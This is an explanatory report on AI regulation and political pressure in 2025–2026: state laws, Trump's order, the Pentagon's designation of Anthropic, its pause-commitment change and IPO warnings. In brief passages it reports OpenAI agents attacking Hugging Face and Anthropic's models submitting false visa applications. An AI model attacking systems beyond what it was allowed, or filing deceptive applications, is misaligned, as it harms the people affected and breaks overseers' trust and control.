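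States can have legitimate reasons to copy another state's law. Bores had earlier copied word for word a California rule on who owns employees' inventions, and technology companies supported it even though it limited them, because it added no new compliance work. He and legislators in about six other states were already discussing their AI bills in a group chat. But when states copy one another, a company that influences the first law gets much of the benefit in the states that copy it, and anyone who investigates only those later states will find little sign of lobbying.

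### Trump's order against state laws

In December 2025, five months after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, Trump tried to discourage those laws without Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he used Executive Order 14365 to put states' federal funding at risk. He directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. States with such laws could lose money left over from a $42 billion federal broadband programme, and he directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state that lost money this way could argue in court that only Congress may attach such conditions.

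California had the most to lose from Trump's executive order, since it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). On 9 January the attorney general set up the task force that the order called for. Its founding memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), argued that differing state laws were especially hard on start-ups, as Sacks had in October. The task force can block a state law only if Commerce refers it, the Justice Department sues and a judge grants an injunction, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains.

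Colorado's AI law, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, required companies to prevent their systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's xAI sued to block it on 9 April, and about two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex, yet exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*). This was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since Trump's order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. A federal court then paused enforcement (AI Law Wiki,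 *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026*, 2026).

The case has little to do with the laws that Sacks blamed on Anthropic. Colorado's law concerns discrimination, and a ruling that it violates equal protection would not affect a duty to publish a safety plan. But the case raises the question of corrosive capture, because the federal government was helping an AI company remove a rule, and the company's owner was the largest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign. Yet the order had singled out Colorado's law four months before xAI sued, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes. The timing suggests the administration disliked the law for its own reasons, though it doesn't rule out earlier lobbying.

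Trump's order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, making it the first state AI law enacted since the order, according to CIO Dive. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. The White House published a framework for federal legislation in March, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, but there was still no comprehensive federal law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Newsom wrote when he signed SB 53 that California would need to align its law with any federal standard that was at least as protective, as quoted in Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

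### California and Britain after the Pentagon's ban

On 30 March 2026, four weeks after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on how the state buys AI. It requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal supply chain risk designation. If the officer finds the designation improper, the state will make sure that its departments can still buy from the company easily. The order does not name Anthropic, and it may not cover the designation that prompted it, since it applies only to "new" ones. Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026) nevertheless connected the order to the Pentagon dispute. The California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) in effect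 did the same by criticising federal attempts to make companies violate their users' privacy and civil rights.

Newsom had interests of his own. He is a Democrat widely expected to run for president, and by his order's count, 33 of the top 50 AI companies are Californian. He also intended to use the state's purchasing power much as Hegseth had used the Pentagon's. In the order, he calls public procurement one of the most powerful tools for shaping how companies behave, and asks officials to recommend ways for suppliers to explain their safeguards against harmful bias and violations of civil liberties. A conservative AI company might complain that California was punishing its views. The order provides some protection against that because the exclusions it seeks are for companies that a court has ruled acted unlawfully, whereas Hegseth acted before any court had heard the case.

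Britain saw an opportunity to attract jobs and investment. The Financial Times reported in April that British officials had drawn up proposals to persuade Anthropic to expand in the country, including a larger London office and a second stock-market listing there. The government had already signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 and had chosen the company to help build an AI assistant for public services. Anthropic's support for regulation evidently did not put British ministers off, but it is not clear that it attracted them either. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the time of the dispute.

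### The European code of practice

In the European Union, officials have more often accused companies of trying to weaken rules. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding law. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied for lighter treatment, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, said that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest. The final Act kept binding duties for these developers. When Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft two months after the deal on the Act, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that its appeals on behalf of European start-ups now looked like a front for American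 lobbying.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A developer can show it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published that July. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so the Commission said it would have to show in some other way that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the Act and that Europe was on the wrong path.

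The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and promised to treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment in the first year. A company that stayed out could expect more questions from regulators. The Commission did not exclude Meta from the European market, or accuse the signatories of seeking protection. These terms favour companies that cooperate, and campaigners had already complained about the large developers' access to the drafters. But any developer may sign, and one that refuses can still comply with the law in other ways.

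Breton wanted binding rules and suspected a company that lobbied against them. Sacks, who wanted few rules, made a similar accusation about a company that lobbied for them. Bores changed his tone about the industry when he thought parts of it were trying to defeat his bill. All three fit the pattern that Yackee found among the losing side at the FDA. Their accusations are weak evidence unless someone can show which company asked for which change to a rule, and even California's unusually detailed committee analysis does not show this.

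The consequences for the companies varied more than officials' statements about them. Breton's criticism embarrassed Mistral but had no other effect, and the groups that fought SB 53 got a lighter law. Meta and Anthropic are the most comparable cases, because each openly refused terms that a government wanted it to accept. Meta kept selling in Europe, and the Act set the maximum fine at 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever was higher. Anthropic was threatened with losing every customer that also supplied the military, under an order that no statute supported.

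## Does the pressure make companies say less about safety?

Other AI companies have now seen what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms and criticises it in public. Their executives might say nothing about safety, make the same points in milder words, or drop the policies that annoy the government. They might also speak up more, because they are angry or because the publicity helps them. Silence and milder wording count as a chilling effect if fear of punishment causes them. Anthropic has not gone quiet, but it is much harder to tell whether other companies have.

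### What the California court found

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California wrote in a heading of her order that the government's actions against Anthropic "have chilled speech". Under the heading she wrote, more cautiously, that "ripple effects" through government contracting risked chilling speech.

Her evidence came mainly from briefs filed in support of Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared the same treatment without any prior "findings or process". Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also supported the company.

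These are mostly predictions by people who wanted Anthropic to win. The contractors complained mainly about cancelled contracts and having to rebuild products without Claude. In her findings on chilled speech, Lin cited nobody who had kept quiet, though someone keeping quiet would be unlikely to sign a brief.

The law did not require her to find one, because the test is how a person of ordinary firmness would react. Anthropic could therefore win on this point even though it had kept talking. The government did not dispute the point, so nobody tested the briefs' claims in court.

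Lin had firmer evidence of what happened to Anthropic's business. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no part in the military dispute. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. Executives at other companies who are considering criticising the government have to weigh the risk that customers may leave long before a court rules and may not return.

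### Softer words and the same positions

Anthropic's tone has changed more than its policies. In December 2025, two months after Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture, Amodei met Trump officials and several senators to try to improve relations. Anthropic was also spending far more on federal lobbying than before, and in February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board.

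Fear could explain these moves, but so could ordinary persuasion. A company that wants a Republican Congress to pass a safety law needs people whom Republicans will listen to. And Amodei was not avoiding controversy at the time. In January, during the Pentagon negotiations, he published his long essay on the abuse of AI by democracies.

The clearest case of softening came in March, after the leak of the memo in which Amodei blamed politics for the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. He publicly apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. But four days later Anthropic made a similar accusation in federal court, suing the government for retaliation.

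Amodei also kept talking to President Trump. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) mentions that the two had a private dinner before the White House lunch in September and reportedly discussed AI regulation. Neither has made public what they said. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House and asked for laws that Trump had shown no sign of wanting.

### The pause commitment

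Anthropic did weaken one important safety promise while under pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks from its models. The original version required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models until it had made the risk acceptable, and many people read this as a promise to pause if it could not.

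On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a third version without that commitment. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* said the two events together "arguably paint a chilling picture". According to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN that the change reflected the company's confidence in its product, not military pressure. A CNN report carried by CP24 (2026) attributed the change to competition.

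Pressure from the Pentagon is the least likely of these explanations. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a promise to pause training had little to do with either. Two days later Amodei publicly refused to drop those limits. Anthropic also released its first risk report and a roadmap of safety goals under the new policy, and it could hardly have written those documents between a meeting with Hegseth and the end of the day.

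Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons of its own. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, some of the safeguards planned for more powerful models were beyond what one company could manage. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security agencies. The third reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate".

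By Anthropic's own account, politics affected its promise, but not through a threat. When the company wrote the original policy, it hoped that rivals would copy its safeguards and that governments would eventually require them. Without that prospect, it saw less reason to pause alone. Officials who oppose regulation can therefore weaken a company's voluntary commitments without punishing anyone. This is a drawback of the administration's policy, but it is not a chilling effect, because it does not depend on the company fearing what officials will do to it.

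Anthropic's explanation is also convenient, since it allows the company to keep building. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who study safety frameworks at the research organisation GovAI, were critical at first but became more favourable as they examined the details. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had always allowed an exception. In the first version it applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

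The new policy divides the old commitments into things Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do and things it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept all of its existing safeguards. However, protecting models from theft by hostile states became a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic no longer specifies safeguards more than one level ahead. Williams and Freund think the change makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They were less alarmed than some other critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

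The old policy had also given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that it thinks add significant risk. It still mostly assesses its own models, because outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Even so, Anthropic disclosed more about safety in this episode, although it promised less.

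Williams and Freund also argued that if only collective action can make AI safe, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. Anthropic later partly addressed this criticism. In June it asked Congress to make outside evaluation compulsory, and in September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October, Anthropic told prospective investors that its public positions and policy advocacy "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic listed its open disputes with Washington, including the supply chain case, the FTC inquiry and the possible return of export controls. It said officials might investigate it, apply rules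 to it selectively or treat it worse in government contracts. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, adds that the company warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

Anthropic did not name Trump or his administration in these warnings, perhaps out of tact or perhaps because securities lawyers usually write that way. But it told investors that it would likely keep supporting political organisations and advocating rules that could raise its costs and slow its growth compared with competitors. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quoted Axios's conclusion that the company "has no plans of changing its behavior".

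Anthropic wrote that regulators had already used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and warned that they might impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". A developer that publishes nothing may escape attention because it gives investigators no account of its models' failures. This can discourage disclosure even when every official acts in good faith. Something similar had happened to Anthropic that month, when it reported its models' false visa applications and the White House rebuked it for reporting them late.

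These statements need some discounting. A company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list anything that might go wrong. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks. *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (The News International, 2026) notes that businesses often warn that changes in government policy may hurt them, and gives SpaceX as a comparison. The prospectus shows that Anthropic considered political retaliation a material risk, but not how likely the company thought it was. Anthropic's statement that it will probably continue its advocacy is more informative, because leaving it out would have been safer.

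### Louder calls and faster growth

If the government wanted to stop AI companies from talking about danger, it failed in 2026. The AI employees' letter in July and several chief executives' support for Amodei's September essay both came after the ban, the designation and the export controls. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that Anthropic filed for its listing only weeks after that essay. Altman and Musk, who backed the essay, had less need than Amodei to prove their independence from the White House.

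The dispute also did not stop Anthropic from growing. Particle News reports that its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a listing. Investors had just put in another $65 billion. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., had abandoned an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute, but others were offering far more. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that revenue per employee rose by about 371 percent in the year before the public filing.

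Some of the public seems to have admired the company's refusal. Within days of Trump's order, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. Some people may have downloaded it only out of curiosity after hearing about it in the news, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Nobody can say how much faster the company would have grown without the dispute. But its growth shows that a company can defy the Pentagon and survive commercially if customers badly want its product and a court blocks the harshest measures within a month.

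Losing the Pentagon's own business did Anthropic little damage. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), and in September it said it had stopped using them. But the July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $50 million every six months. That is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's total revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The serious threat to Anthropic was the order against its other customers, which Lin had suspended.

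### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Too many other things changed in the same year to isolate the effect of political pressure on what companies say about safety. Competitors released stronger models, which made a promise to pause harder to keep. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave executives a new reason to speak about danger regardless of what the White House thought. If executives were also growing more afraid of Washington, their stronger warnings would have hidden it.

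The stock-market listing could also lead Anthropic to say either more or less about safety. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. Shareholders might then press it to speak less about restraint. Securities law also limits what a company may say publicly while it prepares to sell shares, to keep it from promoting the stock outside the prospectus. If Anthropic's executives had become noticeably quieter that autumn, these legal limits would have been as good an explanation as pressure from Trump.

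Silence is also hard to document, because an executive who decides not to write an article has no reason to announce it and may not even remember deciding out of fear. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. Those suppliers may not have shared the concerns, or they may have seen no advantage in mentioning them to someone offering contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, which looks more like taking a competitor's business than complying out of fear, though it could have been a little of both.

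Researchers could still measure part of the effect by counting how often AI companies commented publicly on safety laws before and after 27 February 2026. They could then compare companies that depend heavily on federal contracts with those that have few. If comments fell much more among the dependent companies, that would suggest that fear played a role, since competition and new incidents affected both groups. But there are few companies to compare. Williams and Freund count only twelve, including Anthropic, that have published a safety framework of this kind, so two or three unusual ones could determine the result.

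### Law firms, climate targets and research grants

Law firms provide a better test, because court records show who represents whom. In early 2025 Trump issued executive orders against several large firms that had employed or represented his opponents. The orders restricted the firms' lawyers' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Nine firms made deals with the White House and promised about $940 million in free legal work. Four others sued and won in the trial courts. Anthropic stopped working with Skadden and Latham & Watkins, two of the firms that made deals.

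The *Washington Post* later compared lawsuits against Trump's executive orders during similar periods of his two terms. Large law firms had represented the challengers in roughly 75 percent of the cases in his first term, but in only about 15 percent in his second. The cases differed, and advocacy groups with their own lawyers may have brought more of them the second time. Even so, such a large drop is hard to explain without the orders against law firms. The share fell even though every firm that fought in court had won, which suggests that a legal victory for Anthropic would not by itself reassure other companies.

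The evidence on climate goals is less clear. South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, surveyed about 1,400 companies for a report published in January 2024, and 58 percent said they were telling the public less about their climate work. FactSet, a financial data company, found that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning "ESG" (environmental, social and governance matters) on their earnings calls fell from about 155 in the last quarter of 2021 to 74 in the first quarter of 2023.

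Republican politicians were attacking ESG in those years, but regulators and campaigners were also suing companies for exaggerating how green they were. A company might say less because it feared conservatives or environmentalists, or because its claims had been false. Many of the companies in the survey also kept their targets but stopped advertising them. An AI developer could likewise test its models as carefully as before but publish less about the results. This would not make the models more dangerous, but legislators and customers would find it harder to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

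Scientists have reacted to political attention in a similar way. In 2003, after some members of Congress objected to federal grants for research on sexual behaviour and drug use, a conservative group circulated a list of researchers who held them. The sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the lead researchers and surveyed 82 for *The Chilling Effect* (2008). About half of those surveyed said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics from their research. The National Institutes of Health had defended the grants, so the researchers changed their behaviour without being punished. Kempner had no comparison group, and researchers who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. But her results suggest that looking only for silence would miss much of the effect, because about twice as many researchers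 changed their wording as dropped a topic.

### Companies that only watched

Trump had issued an order against only one of the nine law firms that settled, Paul Weiss. The other eight made their deals after seeing what his orders did to other firms, though some also faced a federal inquiry into their hiring. If AI companies behave the same way, Anthropic's punishment will mostly affect companies that the government never had to threaten.

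Anthropic is a poor guide to how those companies will react, because it could lose the Pentagon's business with little harm. Suppose a start-up has $20 million in revenue, half of it from defence work, and spends $15 million a year. A designation like Anthropic's would cut its revenue to $10 million, and it might go bankrupt before its legal challenge was decided. Its chief executive could agree with Amodei's essay entirely and still sensibly decide not to sign anything. The D.C. Circuit's September decision, which made retaliation harder to prove, makes such caution more reasonable.

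Outside evaluators may be in a similar position now that the FTC's investigation includes METR. A small organisation might leave the most alarming conclusion out of its reports, which would reduce what the public learns about AI safety more than a large company's cautious press release would.

Other companies may also have learned from Anthropic's retreat on pausing. Many had modelled their safety frameworks on its policy, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything like the new version's risk reports. This would leave evidence, unlike a decision to keep quiet, because anyone can compare a company's new framework with its old one.
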